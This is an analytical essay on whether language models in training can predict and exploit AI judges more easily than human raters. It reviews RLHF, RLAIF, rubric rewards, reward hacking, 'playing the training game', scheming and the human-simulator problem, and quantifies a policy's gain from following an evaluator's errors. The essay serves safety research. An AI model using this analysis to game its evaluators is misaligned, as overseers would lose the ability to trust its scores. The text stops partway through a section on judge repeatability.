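# Whether AI judges are easier for trained models to predict than human raters

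## How human raters and AI judges train a model, and what it means to predict one

A large language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. Developers then train it further to behave as an assistant. In much of this later training, an evaluator scores or compares the model's outputs, and the training procedure adjusts the model towards outputs like those that did well. At first the evaluators were people, but increasingly the evaluator is another language model, called an AI judge.

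The change affects what the model under training (the "policy") can learn about its evaluator. Every evaluator makes mistakes, and a policy that can predict them can earn reward for outputs the developers never wanted. It therefore matters whether an AI judge's mistakes are easier to predict than a human rater's. There is also a serious argument in favor of AI judges, that they are more consistent than people and easier to audit. Weighing these considerations requires some detail on how verdicts are used in training, because human raters influence the policy less directly than the phrase "human feedback" suggests.

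### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard method for training a model with human raters is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used an early form of it in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on several tasks, including summarising news articles and Reddit posts. For each text, the model produced four candidate summaries and a paid rater picked the best. The team asked for comparisons because raters in early trials had trouble giving consistent scores on an absolute scale.

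The next step is to fit a reward model to these choices. This is a second network that takes a text and a candidate summary and returns a single number, r. The assumption is that the chance of a rater picking a given candidate is e^r for that candidate, divided by the sum of e^r over all four. Training then adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

Only then does the policy start to change. It writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scores well. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty from each score, so that the full reward was

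R = r − β log(π / ρ)

where π is the probability that the current policy gives to the output, ρ is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Part of its job was to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's numbers still meant something.

The policy generated two million outputs in this stage, and the reward model scored each one. Raters had made at most 60,000 choices for summarisation, so there were more than 30 scores for every human choice. For two simpler tasks, which asked for cheerful or vividly descriptive prose, 5,000 choices were enough, so there were 400 scores for every choice.

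### Two ways to use an AI judge

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces human raters with a language model. Lee, Phatale and colleagues tried two forms of it at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024).

In the more conservative form, the AI judge replaces the human raters in choosing between responses. The team gave a large model, PaLM 2, instructions, a text and two candidate responses, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the answers "1" and "2". They then repeated this with the candidates in the opposite order and averaged the results, because the judge tended to favour one position. They fitted a reward model to these labels and used it to score the policy's responses, as in RLHF.

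The other form, direct RLAIF, has no reward model. The judge rates every new output from 1 to 10 while the policy trains, and the reward is the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each. Lee and colleagues wanted to avoid what they call staleness: a reward model learns from the starting policy's outputs, and as the policy changes, its outputs look less and less like anything in that sample. In their test on helpful dialogue the judge and the starting policy were the same model, down to the weights. (People liked the results of human and AI feedback about equally, a finding that needs more care than a headline gives it.)

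A prompt that asks only for a score from 1 to 10 leaves the criteria unstated, so many developers give the judge a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's outputs. Some rubrics ask for a mark on each of several dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity. The most fine-grained rubrics consist of yes-or-no checks.

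In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used checks like these for questions in medicine and science. Working from a reference answer, a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question and labelled each essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The team weighted these labels 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A judge then decided which criteria a response met, and the reward was the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight of all the criteria. With two essential criteria and one optional one, a response that met one essential criterion and the optional one would earn 1.3 out of 2.3, or about 0.57. A variant that showed the judge the whole list and asked for one overall score did somewhat better in their tests, but it didn't show how the judge reached that score.

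### Why developers turned to AI judges

The most obvious reason to use AI judges is cost. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels were more than ten times cheaper than human ones. In *Autorubric* (2026), a small training run of 50 steps with rubric rewards cost about $12 in judge fees. Each step had 32 prompts with eight responses to each, so judging cost roughly a tenth of a cent per response.

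In *Lecture 7* of a course based on a textbook about RLHF, Lambert points out that synthetic data also arrives much faster than human data. He dates its success in this stage of training to the arrival of models of GPT-4's class, because the feedback was not good enough before then.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) notes that people struggle to evaluate complex behaviour from systems that surpass them at a task. Length makes work hard to evaluate well before systems reach that level. A rater can compare four short summaries in a minute or two, but might need an afternoon to check a research report with dozens of citations. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a project that trains models to write such reports, the AI judge receives one criterion at a time, is told to ignore every other quality of the answer, and returns a score from 0 to 2.

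Developers in 2026 grade answers in different ways. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, so developers rarely have to choose between people and AI judges. For tasks that no program can check, the Chinese company DeepSeek has publicly gone furthest towards AI judging. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes replacing conventional reward models with rubrics and using the policy network itself as the judge. The same weights write and grade the answers, and reinforcement learning trains them to do both. DeepSeek still uses a small, varied set of human annotations.

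Anthropic also still uses human raters. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September, lists preference selection among the jobs of its crowd workers. OpenAI has let customers train models against a prompted judge of their own design, a service it is now withdrawing. Its guide to the feature, *Graders*, warns about policies that learn to exploit the judge.

### The policy usually faces a machine either way

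Under RLHF, a reward model scores the policy's outputs, and people affect the policy only through the votes used to fit that model. For the policy, then, the choice between human raters and an AI judge is mostly not a choice between a varied crowd and a single program.

In the OpenAI experiments on prose style, raters judged only the starting model's outputs. For summarisation, the team kept collecting votes as the policy changed and refitted the reward model nineteen times. They found this hard to run and hard to check for quality. They recommended working in repeated batches, each time collecting votes, fitting the reward model, and then training the policy with the reward model frozen.

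| Method | Who supplies the verdicts | What scores the policy's new outputs |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Human raters | A reward model fitted to the raters' choices |
| RLAIF with a reward model | An AI judge | A reward model fitted to the judge's choices |
| Direct RLAIF | An AI judge | The AI judge |

Some methods skip the scoring step. Direct preference optimisation, which Zhong and colleagues cover in their survey, trains the policy directly on stored pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, so no evaluator judges new outputs.

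A frozen reward model removes the protection against prediction that disagreement among human raters might otherwise provide. The disagreement affects how the model is fitted, but the frozen model then returns the same score each time it receives the same text. If there are too few votes, the model may also fit accidents of the sample, turning random errors by a few raters into a fixed quirk that the policy can find by trial and error. Ziegler and colleagues trained on their votes for only one pass to limit such overfitting. Gunjal and colleagues, who propose a competing method, argue that reward models trained on preferences come to rely on response length, formatting and annotators' biases.

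The comparison is therefore often between two models, a reward model trained on human judgments and an AI judge given a prompt. A developer can read the judge's prompt, but nobody can read a reward model's criteria from its weights. One of OpenAI's sample prompts awards 1 for an exact match with a reference answer, 0.5 for an answer "somewhat similar in meaning" and 0 for anything else. The prompt leaves open what the judge will count as somewhat similar, so a policy has to learn that from the scores, as it would with a reward model.

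### Four things "easier to predict" can mean

People who call an evaluator predictable may have any of four properties in mind, and an evaluator can have one without the others.

A judge may have little noise, meaning that its verdicts on the same item vary little beyond any pattern a policy could learn. Human verdicts can be very noisy. When Ziegler and his co-authors rated sets of four outputs themselves, they chose the same one about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, even though they shared an understanding of the task and were trying to be consistent.

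A judge may also be easy to predict because its standard is simple. A simple standard takes few examples to learn, whether a person or an AI applies it. In the same experiments, 5,000 votes on prose style trained a policy about as well as 20,000 did, while summaries kept improving up to 60,000 votes, at least on automatic measures. People did the voting in both cases, so the difference comes from the task and from what the network had already learned about it.

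A policy may also start with a good deal of information about its evaluator, before the first verdict, because the two share training. The clearest example is the dialogue test by Lee and colleagues, in which one set of weights served as both judge and starting policy, so the policy began with the same tendencies that shaped the judge's preferences. Whether a policy can use those tendencies to get favorable verdicts is a separate, empirical question.

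Finally, the evaluator's systematic errors may be predictable. A systematic error is a repeatable gap between the evaluator's usual verdict and what the developers want rewarded. In the summarisation experiment, raters had instructions to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but none about copying, and copied sentences are quick to verify. Raters preferred the first three sentences of an article to a human-written summary 89% of the time. The policy learned to copy, and on news articles 98% of the sentences in its summaries came whole from the source. The copied text was accurate, since a copied sentence usually stays true, but Ziegler and colleagues had wanted summaries and conceded that their raters had measured something else.

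Training rewards a policy for departing from the intended standard only when the errors in the verdicts are systematic and predictable. Suppose that by the developers' standard a good paraphrase deserves 7 and a copied extract 5, but raters add 3 points to anything copied, and each verdict also varies randomly by a few points in either direction. Over many verdicts the random errors cancel, so the extract averages 8 and the paraphrase 7, and the policy learns to copy. Removing the random errors would only make it learn this sooner, whereas removing the 3-point bonus would lead it to learn to paraphrase, though slowly because of the remaining noise.

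Like low noise, quick learning and shared training bring a policy sooner to whatever the evaluator rewards. If the evaluator's usual verdict matched the intended standard everywhere, a policy that could predict every verdict would still have no better plan than to do the task well. Evaluator modelling means choosing outputs by predicting what the evaluator will approve. It earns extra reward only where the usual verdict and the intended standard diverge. In those places, low noise, quick learning and shared training make things worse because they help the policy find the gap.

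OpenAI advises customers to compare the judge's scores with those of human experts, and to suspect "grader hacking" when a model scores well with the judge but badly with the experts. This test depends on the experts being closer to the intended standard than the judge is. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe the same failure with rubrics as a kind of overfitting, in which the policy learns a particular list of criteria too well and loses the qualities those criteria were meant to measure.

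The Manning edition of Lambert's textbook gives the rule of thumb that human data is "high-noise and low-bias", in contrast to synthetic preference data. Bias here means systematic error, so if the rule holds, people are the safer evaluators despite their disagreements. The 60% agreement among OpenAI's researchers fits "high-noise" well. But "low-bias" is a poor description of the summary ratings, because those raters made a large, regular error that a policy learned over two million attempts.

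## Theoretical arguments that AI judges are easier or harder to model

Researchers developed most of the theory about models predicting their evaluators with human evaluators in mind. Some of it applies unchanged to AI judges, but some depends on facts about people, such as how much text they have written about themselves.

### Arguments first made about people

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the security camera will show after a given series of actions. Another part, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter by watching the video and labelling the right answers.

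Two different reporters would do well in this training. A "direct translator" answers from what the system has worked out about the vault. A "human simulator" answers with what a person watching the video would believe. The two agree whenever the person is right. But if a thief has tampered with the camera so well that no viewer could tell, the translator reports a theft and the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Training doesn't favor the translator. Both reporters fit the labels perfectly if the labels contain no mistakes, but the simulator fits better if they contain any, because it copies the mistakes.

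This argument also applies to AI judges, since one that mislabels some videos would favour a reporter that simulates the judge. Christiano and colleagues consider a similar case in which the human labeller has help from AI assistants, which they assume to be honest and very capable. A reporter that simulates an unaided person does badly on the improved labels, but one that simulates the aided person still does well. A better evaluator makes fewer mistakes for a simulator to copy, but training still rewards copying the ones that remain.

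However, simulating an AI judge may take a different amount of computation than simulating a human. Christiano and colleagues consider penalising a reporter for the computation it uses, to discourage it from simulating the human evaluator. They hope that a human simulator has to reason through a whole human picture of the world, while a translator can look up the answer. They doubt that this is enough, since translating from a very large model could also take a lot of computation. If the evaluator is an AI judge built from the policy's own weights, the policy already contains most of what it needs to simulate that judge, so the penalty would discourage simulation less. A judge that writes thousands of words of reasoning before each verdict would be harder to simulate, because an exact simulation would take about as much computation as the judging itself.

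*Without specific countermeasures* (Cotra, 2022) describes a company that trains a very capable model, "Alex", on human feedback. Alex's overall strategy in training becomes "playing the training game", which means making its behaviour look as good as possible to the evaluators and knowingly disregarding their intent wherever that earns more reward. In the simplest case, the evaluators are wrong about a fact and Alex knows better. Cotra's example is a model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s, which would lose reward for saying that the Earth goes round the Sun.

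That incentive would be the same with a mistaken AI judge. Cotra's account of how Alex learns about its evaluators is more specific to people. Alex talks with them, receives their ratings and reads what they write, until it understands them the way an English student knows how a professor's politics affect the marking. But Cotra also expects such a model to be good at machine learning research, including writing automated reward signals for models much like itself. A model with that skill would know a good deal about AI judges before any scored its work.

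Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, defines a "training-gamer" as a model that understands the process that assigns its reward and aims to do well on some part of it, whether the score comes from a person, a reward model or another automatic process. He compares it to an engineer who works for good performance reviews rather than good widgets. He also warns against assuming that training produces such models. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, which leaves open what goals, if any, the model ends up with. But even a model that doesn't aim at reward loses reward when the evaluator dislikes an honest answer, so it can learn by trial and error to give answers that match the evaluator's errors, without predicting the evaluator's judgments. Predicting them would let it learn this sooner and do the same in situations where it has not yet been rewarded for it.

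Yudkowsky makes the strongest claim about people's errors. In MIRI's *AGI ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, he writes that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". He argues that the best explanation of human ratings therefore includes the errors, so a model that learns the ratings perfectly also learns the errors. He doesn't compare people with AI judges, and it is not obvious that people's errors are more predictable. AI judges can also make errors that are easy to describe. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward signals, cites AI judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon.

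The colon example also shows that "predictable" covers two abilities, guessing a rater's errors in advance and confirming them by trial. A policy that knows a lot about people can guess that a rater will like flattery. It could hardly guess that a judge will accept a colon, but once it has tried one and been rewarded, it can expect the same result next time. On this view, an AI judge's errors are harder to guess than people's but easier to confirm.

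### The reward for following the evaluator

A simple model can quantify what a policy gains by following its evaluator. Suppose that in each comparison the policy submits one of two outputs, and the evaluator compares it with the other. The policy earns 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Let e be the share of comparisons on which the evaluator's usual verdict is wrong by the intended standard, and let c be the probability that a single verdict matches the usual one.

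A policy that always submits what the evaluator usually prefers wins with probability c. A policy that always follows the intended standard also wins with probability c where the usual verdict is right, but where it is wrong this policy wins only when the evaluator departs from its own habit, which has probability 1 − c. The difference between the two policies is

c − [(1 − e)c + e(1 − c)] = e(2c − 1)

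The table shows this for an evaluator whose usual verdict is wrong on 20% of comparisons. The values of c are illustrative but close to consistency figures from AlpacaFarm, which simulated human raters with language models.

| | Pool of people | One AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (c) | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Wins per 100 when following the usual verdict | 65 | 90 |
| Wins per 100 when following the intended standard | 59 | 74 |
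| Gain from following the evaluator | 6 | 16 |

With equal rates of systematic error, a model gains almost three times as much from following the AI judge's mistakes as from following people's. For the gain to be no larger than with people, the judge's error rate must be at most 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%, of theirs. If people's usual verdict is wrong on 20% of comparisons, the judge's must be wrong on no more than 7.5%. The formula doesn't show whether AI judges meet this demanding standard. The comparison sets e equal for both only to isolate the effect of consistency.

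The same consistency also strengthens the reward for good work. On the 80 comparisons in which the usual verdict is right, submitting the better output instead of the worse one gains 24 wins with people and 64 with the AI judge. With either kind of judge, good work gains four times as many wins as following the judge's errors, so greater consistency strengthens both rewards without changing their ratio.

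Its main effect may be on the speed of training. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses training in which an unreliable checker marks a policy's outputs right or wrong. It defines J as the chance that the checker accepts a good output minus the chance that it accepts a bad one. Bad outputs eventually die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative, and the size of J affects how long this takes. When the checker errs equally often in both directions, J is 2c − 1, the same factor as above. In the paper's formula for the late stage of training, the time needed is proportional to √(c(1 − c))/(2c − 1). By that measure, a policy judged by people at c = 0.65 would take about four times as long as one judged by an AI at 0.90. On comparisons where the usual verdict is wrong, J is negative, and both policies move towards the wrong output at different speeds.

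Experiments with random errors mostly support the idea that noise slows training. In one case that Gupta and Joshi report, the model Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics test when the training rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped, against 76% with clean rewards. However, a Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% were flipped. Such tests also leave out persistent blind spots, the kind of error at issue here. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) is optimistic about noise, but it draws its controlled errors afresh each time the policy encounters a problem, so it does not model these blind spots.

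Noise in people's votes can limit how far a policy exploits their errors, as well as slow it down, if training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting model, as RLHF usually does. A reward model fitted to pairwise votes gives the usually preferred output a lead of ln(c/(1 − c)), which is 0.62 for the people in the example and 2.2 for the AI judge. With the penalty from the OpenAI formula and β set to 1, the best policy multiplies its starting odds of giving the wrongly favoured output by 1.9 under the people and by 9 under the AI judge, so people's disagreement gives real protection. With β at 0.1, the factors are nearly 500 and more than three billion, and either is enough to make a fairly common bad habit dominant. The protection therefore depends on a strong penalty, which also limits how much the policy can improve.

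The calculation also assumes that each verdict's random error is independent of the others, that the policy knows the usual verdict and can produce both outputs, and that c is the same across comparisons. An evaluator may well be less consistent on the comparisons it gets wrong, since many of them will be close or confusing, and the gain would then be smaller than in the table. But an evaluator's errors could also be its most consistent verdicts. OpenAI's raters favoured copied summaries 89% of the time, so on that mistake people were about as consistent as the AI judge in the example.

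*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) planted errors in a checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the keyword "python", the policy's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the checker made a planted error only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. Correct answers were within the policy's reach and earned reward more reliably. An inconsistent evaluator can therefore prevent an exploit, provided that honest work earns more reward than the exploit does.

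### What a policy can find out about its evaluator

The formula assumes that the policy has already learned the usual verdict. Whether AI judges are easier to model depends largely on how a policy could learn it.

The most discussed argument that AI judges are easier to predict is that, unlike human raters, they can share architecture and training data with the policy they judge. A baseline in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) uses a frozen copy of Qwen3.5-9B to judge a policy that starts from the same model, an arrangement also used in Google's dialogue test.

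But language models learn from text that people wrote, much of it about what other people like, believe and get wrong. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), an OpenAI paper on training strong models with labels from weaker ones, describes this as a limitation of its own experiments. It argues that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so they may easily imitate a human supervisor's errors. The strong models in the experiments had no comparable training in imitating weak models, and the larger ones may even have been worse at it. For this reason, an AI judge from a different family, or a much weaker one, could be less familiar to a policy than an ordinary person is. This difference shrinks as models learn from more text written by other models. It also shrinks to the extent that a judge has learned to grade as people do, since knowledge of people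 then helps to predict the judge.

Access to an AI judge can also make it easier to model, because it can score as many outputs as a developer will pay for. In the experiments of *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the policy writes eight responses to each query, an AI judge scores them against a rubric, and training makes the responses that scored higher than the rest of their group more likely. The score differences within each group provide evidence of what the judge rewards. If responses differ mainly in tone and the warmer ones keep scoring higher, the policy becomes warmer.

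The reward model in RLHF can also be queried without limit, so this consideration favours human raters only where they score the policy's outputs directly, which is rare. A policy can't choose its queries freely either, because it only receives verdicts on outputs it produces. In the arithmetic experiments, the damage from a planted error depended on how much reward the error gave and how often the policy produced the trigger before training. A judge's tendency to reward a bare colon does no harm if no policy ever submits one. Knowledge from pretraining matters because it affects what a policy tries first, and most language models flatter without being prompted to.

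A single AI judge is also a fixed target. A training run can use the same weights and prompt throughout, whereas human raters have different opinions and the pool's membership changes. In the essay's *Appendices* on the blog Cold Takes, Cotra considers whether such variety would help. With many kinds of raters, the errors of one might cancel those of another, making honesty the policy's safest course. Cotra expects this to help somewhat but not to solve the problem, because a capable model would look for clues to what kind of person is grading the current task, and some tactics, such as flattery, work on nearly everyone.

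That argument favours rotating AI judges. A conversation may reveal a user's politics, but if a developer picks the judge at random after the policy has answered, nothing in the conversation can reveal which judge it will be. The policy can then only exploit errors that most of the candidate judges share. Developers can also change AI judges far more easily than they can recruit and train a new group of people. *QUBRIC* (2026), which presents a method for designing questions and rubrics together, repeated the training with three different judges, kept everything else the same, and obtained policies of comparable quality. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) goes further and lets the evaluator change during training.

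Rotating judges helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading AI judges provide about as much information as two independent ones. The similar results in *QUBRIC* could mean that a good rubric leaves little room for a judge's own preferences, or that the judges have the same preferences. The comparison cannot distinguish these explanations because another AI model graded the finished policies.

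The judge's prompt does less than one might expect to make AI judges easier to model than human raters. The prompt describes what the judge should look for, often in a standard form, so a policy trained on text about such prompts can guess much of the wording. But human raters also work from written instructions. Both sets of instructions state the intended standard, or an attempt at it, so a policy that follows them closely is mostly doing what the developers want. Mistakes come from how the judge or rater applies the instructions, which the instructions themselves don't describe.

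Whether an AI judge is easier to model than human raters depends on the judge and on how the human ratings are used. A frozen judge from the policy's own model family, used alone for a long training run, is probably easier to model than a pool of people who score outputs directly. The fixed reward model in RLHF is nearly as consistent and available as the judge, so the main remaining reason to expect the judge to be easier to model is its closer relation to the policy.

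### Sharing a mistake and predicting one

People who argue from shared training often conflate two cases. A policy may share its judge's false belief, or it may know that the belief is false and expect the judge to act on it. The policy gains from modelling its judge only in the second case.

Suppose a policy and its judge both wrongly believe that a certain drug is safe in pregnancy. When a user asks about the drug, a policy that states its own belief says the drug is safe, and the judge approves. A policy that predicts what the judge will approve gives the same answer and receives the same reward, so training doesn't favor it over the first. The user still gets a dangerous answer that the judge's verdicts will never correct, but the cause is a mistake both models share.

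In the human simulator argument, Christiano and colleagues consider a similar case, where the labels are so good that the simulator is wrong only when the system itself has failed to detect the tampering. The direct translator then gives the same wrong answer, because it can only report what the system has inferred, so these examples don't distinguish the honest translator from the dishonest simulator.

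If the policy shares a fraction s of its judge's systematic errors, it can knowingly exploit only the rest, and the gain from evaluator modelling falls to e(1 − s)(2c − 1). With the AI judge from the example, a policy that shared 62.5% of the judge's errors would gain 6 wins per 100, the same as a policy that faced the pool of people and shared none of their errors. Other things equal, a close relation between policy and judge could therefore reduce the gain from evaluator modelling. A policy trained on human writing presumably shares many of people's errors too, which would also reduce its gain with human raters.

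Shared errors are still harmful. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the answer key for a set of mathematics problems contained wrong answers that the model had given. Accuracy fell further as the share of these labels grew, by 1.5 points when they made up 10% of the key and by 9.8 points when they made up all of it. The policy lost the chance to learn that it was wrong and became more confident in its mistakes, even though it had nothing to exploit. A judge that shares the model's mistakes has the same effect, and a developer who watches only the judge's scores will not notice, because they look good throughout.

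A policy has an incentive to model the judge when it has information that the judge lacks. Training can create this gap, because the frozen copy of Qwen3.5-9B stays the same while the policy it scores keeps learning. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which a checker without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. No policy was training against the checker in that test, so the strong model's errors were harder to spot even though it had not been rewarded for hiding them. If a policy like the strong model could identify its own wrong answers, it could have submitted most of them without the checker rejecting them.

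Once a policy has more knowledge than a judge that shares its training, it can predict the judge's verdict on an answer by estimating roughly what verdict it would have given without the extra knowledge. People do something similar when they recall what they believed before they learned better. Shared training therefore leaves the policy fewer errors to exploit but makes the remaining ones easier to predict. Which effect is larger will depend on how far the policy is ahead of its judge, so a judge that is harmless early in a run may not be harmless at the end.

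A knowledge gap can also exist between two models with identical weights. Christiano and colleagues describe a person who operates a vault and tries to fool an equally able observer. The operator exploits one of a hundred possible flaws in the vault's camera software, while the observer checks a few others and finds nothing wrong. The operator knows more only because the operator made the plan. Similarly, a policy that has spent an hour on a research report has a record of which sources failed to open and which figures it estimated. A judge that sees only the finished report lacks that record, whatever model it runs on. Giving the judge the policy's working and tool logs would close part of the gap, but switching to an equally uninformed judge from another company would not.

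## How consistent human raters and AI judges are

The previous section's worked example used consistency values of 65% for a pool of people and 90% for an AI judge. These are close to what Dubois, Li and colleagues measured in *AlpacaFarm* (2023). The experiment is old and its models are weak by current standards, but it trained policies the same way on human votes and on GPT-4's votes, and people graded both kinds of policy.

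### The same training on human and AI votes

Dubois and colleagues wanted to simulate human feedback cheaply so that researchers could compare training methods without paying raters each time. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small open model, to follow instructions, had it write pairs of answers, and paid crowdworkers to pick the better answer in each pair. They also collected votes from GPT-4, using a single prompt and a temperature of zero (temperature controls how random a model's output is). They fitted a reward model to each set of votes and trained policies against that model, as in RLHF.

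One measure of consistency is how often one vote differs from the majority of three others on the same pair of answers. This rate was 0.35 for people and 0.10 for GPT-4. The order of the two answers was shuffled, so part of GPT-4's 0.10 may come from the order rather than from randomness.

These errors may overstate the inconsistency, because a majority of three votes is not always the evaluator's usual verdict. If all pairs were equally hard to judge, an error of 0.35 would mean that a single human vote matches the usual verdict 73% of the time. The match rate would be as low as 65% only if people agreed unanimously on some pairs and split evenly on the rest. For GPT-4, the range is about 90% to 92%. If c is 73% for people and 92% for GPT-4, the formula e(2c − 1) implies that a policy gains a little under twice as much from following the AI judge's errors as from following people's, instead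 of almost three times as much.

The team then optimised increasingly hard against each reward model and tracked the win rate, the share of answers that graders preferred to those of Davinci003, an earlier OpenAI model. When people did both the voting and the grading, the win rate rose and then fell, which is the sign of overoptimisation. When GPT-4 did both, the win rate didn't fall.

Dubois and colleagues suggest that inconsistent votes cause the decline. A reward model fitted to noisy votes predicts the voters poorly, and a policy optimised hard against it exploits its errors. GPT-4's votes vary so little that a reward model can easily predict them. To test this explanation, they flipped some of the AI votes at random, and 25% was the smallest share that brought overoptimisation back. Replacing the single prompt with a pool of 13 AI judges, built from three models and various prompts,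 did not bring it back unless they also flipped votes.

This result is good evidence that AI judges' consistency leaves a policy fewer accidental flaws to exploit, which is one argument for using them. But it also supports the worry that trained models can predict AI judges more easily than human raters, because it shows that a second network can learn the AI judge's preferences more easily than people's.

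The GPT-4 curve also can't show whether the policy exploited GPT-4's own systematic errors. If GPT-4 overrates answers written as lists, the reward model learns to favour lists, the policy writes more of them, and GPT-4 overrates them again when it grades the results. The win rate then rises whether or not the policy has become more helpful. A fall in the win rate reveals a gap between the reward model and the grader, but when the grader also supplied the votes, the win rate can't reveal errors they share.

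The human curve has the same weakness. In one comparison, human raters gave a policy trained on human votes a higher win rate than ChatGPT, 55% against 53%. Dubois and colleagues think length explains this surprising result, because they had told ChatGPT to keep its answers short and the raters preferred longer ones.

It is more informative to have people grade policies trained on each kind of vote:

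| Method | Source of votes | Win rate with human graders |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | People | 55% |
| Best of 16 answers, picked by the reward model | People | 51% |
| Reinforcement learning | GPT-4, one prompt | 50% |
| Starting model | None | 44% |
| Reinforcement learning | 13 AI judges, with a quarter of votes flipped | 43% |

Consistency clearly helped the policies trained on AI votes. Votes from the single GPT-4 prompt produced a gain of six points, while those from the noisy pool produced none. Human votes were also noisy, but they produced a gain of eleven points. They were closer to what the graders wanted, which more than made up for their inconsistency.

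That advantage comes partly from the study design, since crowdworkers both supplied the votes and graded the results. The difference between 55% and 50% is also only about two standard errors. The difference suggests that GPT-4's preferences differ from the crowd's in ways that affect training, but it doesn't show which are closer to the intended standard. Another measurement supports this. The majority of four votes from one of the team's best GPT-4 prompts differed from the majority of four human votes on about a third of pairs. Some of that disagreement is noise left in the human majority, but GPT-4 was consistent enough that little of it can be noise on the AI side.

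### What makes human votes inconsistent

The human error of 0.35 comes from comparing votes by different people, so it combines disagreement between people with each person's own inconsistency. The experiment doesn't separate the two. Dubois and colleagues included both in their simulator, using 13 judges to simulate disagreement and random flips to simulate inconsistency. But they chose to flip 25% of votes because that reproduced overoptimisation, and they had no measurement of how often a rater changes their mind.

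Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, report that existing benchmarks for generated text contain no data on how well individual human raters agree with themselves. Many comparisons of human and AI consistency are therefore unfair to people. Repeated runs of one AI judge should be compared with repeated ratings by one person, and agreement among different AI judges with agreement among different people.

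Differences between people are often predictable, such as a preference for short answers or for formal ones, but one person's random changes of mind are not. Under RLHF, though, both mostly act as noise in fitting the reward model.

People can also become more consistent. Haldar and Hockenmaier report how closely human raters agreed in SummEval, a collection of 1,700 machine-written summaries. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.49 among crowdworkers and 0.41 among experts. The experts reached 0.71 after a second round of annotation. An error rate like 0.35 describes a particular group doing a particular task, and better procedures may reduce it.

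Some of the variation in human ratings is systematic. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six language models on three tasks. They told some participants that their model was more advanced than it was, and others that it was less advanced. Those who expected a better model rated it higher at the start. The gap narrowed with use but did not close, even though what participants were told did not affect the quality of their work. Raters who compare two unlabelled answers have less to base expectations on, so the effect on training data is probably smaller.

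In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters notice when their choices are switched. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. After some choices, a new page showed the response they had chosen and asked why they chose it. On four trials per person, the page instead showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their choice.

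Participants missed 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. Many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. One had picked an answer explaining how Venus, the morning star, came to be linked with Lucifer. The page then showed a reply calling Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

This result doesn't measure how often people would change their votes if asked again, because someone who fails to spot a swap might still make the original choice a second time. Participants' explanations matched the response they had really chosen more often (34.5%) than the substitute (21%). Another 9% identified the swap, and the rest were too vague to trace. Participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, which is better evidence of inconsistency.

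Wu then gave fifteen AI judges a version of the test. After a judge chose a response and explained why, the next message thanked it for choosing the other response and asked for details. Nine judges accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4% to 33%. But the judges had an advantage, because their original choice and reasons were still in the conversation, while the human participants saw only the substitute. When Wu removed the reasons and left only the choice, four judges did significantly worse. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

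Open pressure had a much larger effect. In another condition, the message correctly stated which response the judge had chosen, then said that the other was much better and that the judge should reconsider. The median rate of giving in was 91.4% across thirteen judges. Two other judges were left out because of a coding error.

The judges moved towards whatever opinion the message expressed, which is a systematic error and easy to predict. This figure doesn't measure their consistency in a normal training run, where nobody argues with the judge. But a policy could exploit the error if praise for an answer had the same effect when written into the answer itself. Wu's experiment didn't test this, because the pressure came from the experimenter and not from the response under review.

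### How often AI judges repeat their verdicts

AI judges are most consistent when developers set the temperature to zero and keep everything else fixed. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured repeatability for 16 judges, including models released in early 2026. On a scale where 1 means a judge always agrees with itself, the average was 0.943 on MT-Bench, a set of conversations labeled with human preferences, and 0.911 on JudgeBench, which has harder questions with objectively correct answers.

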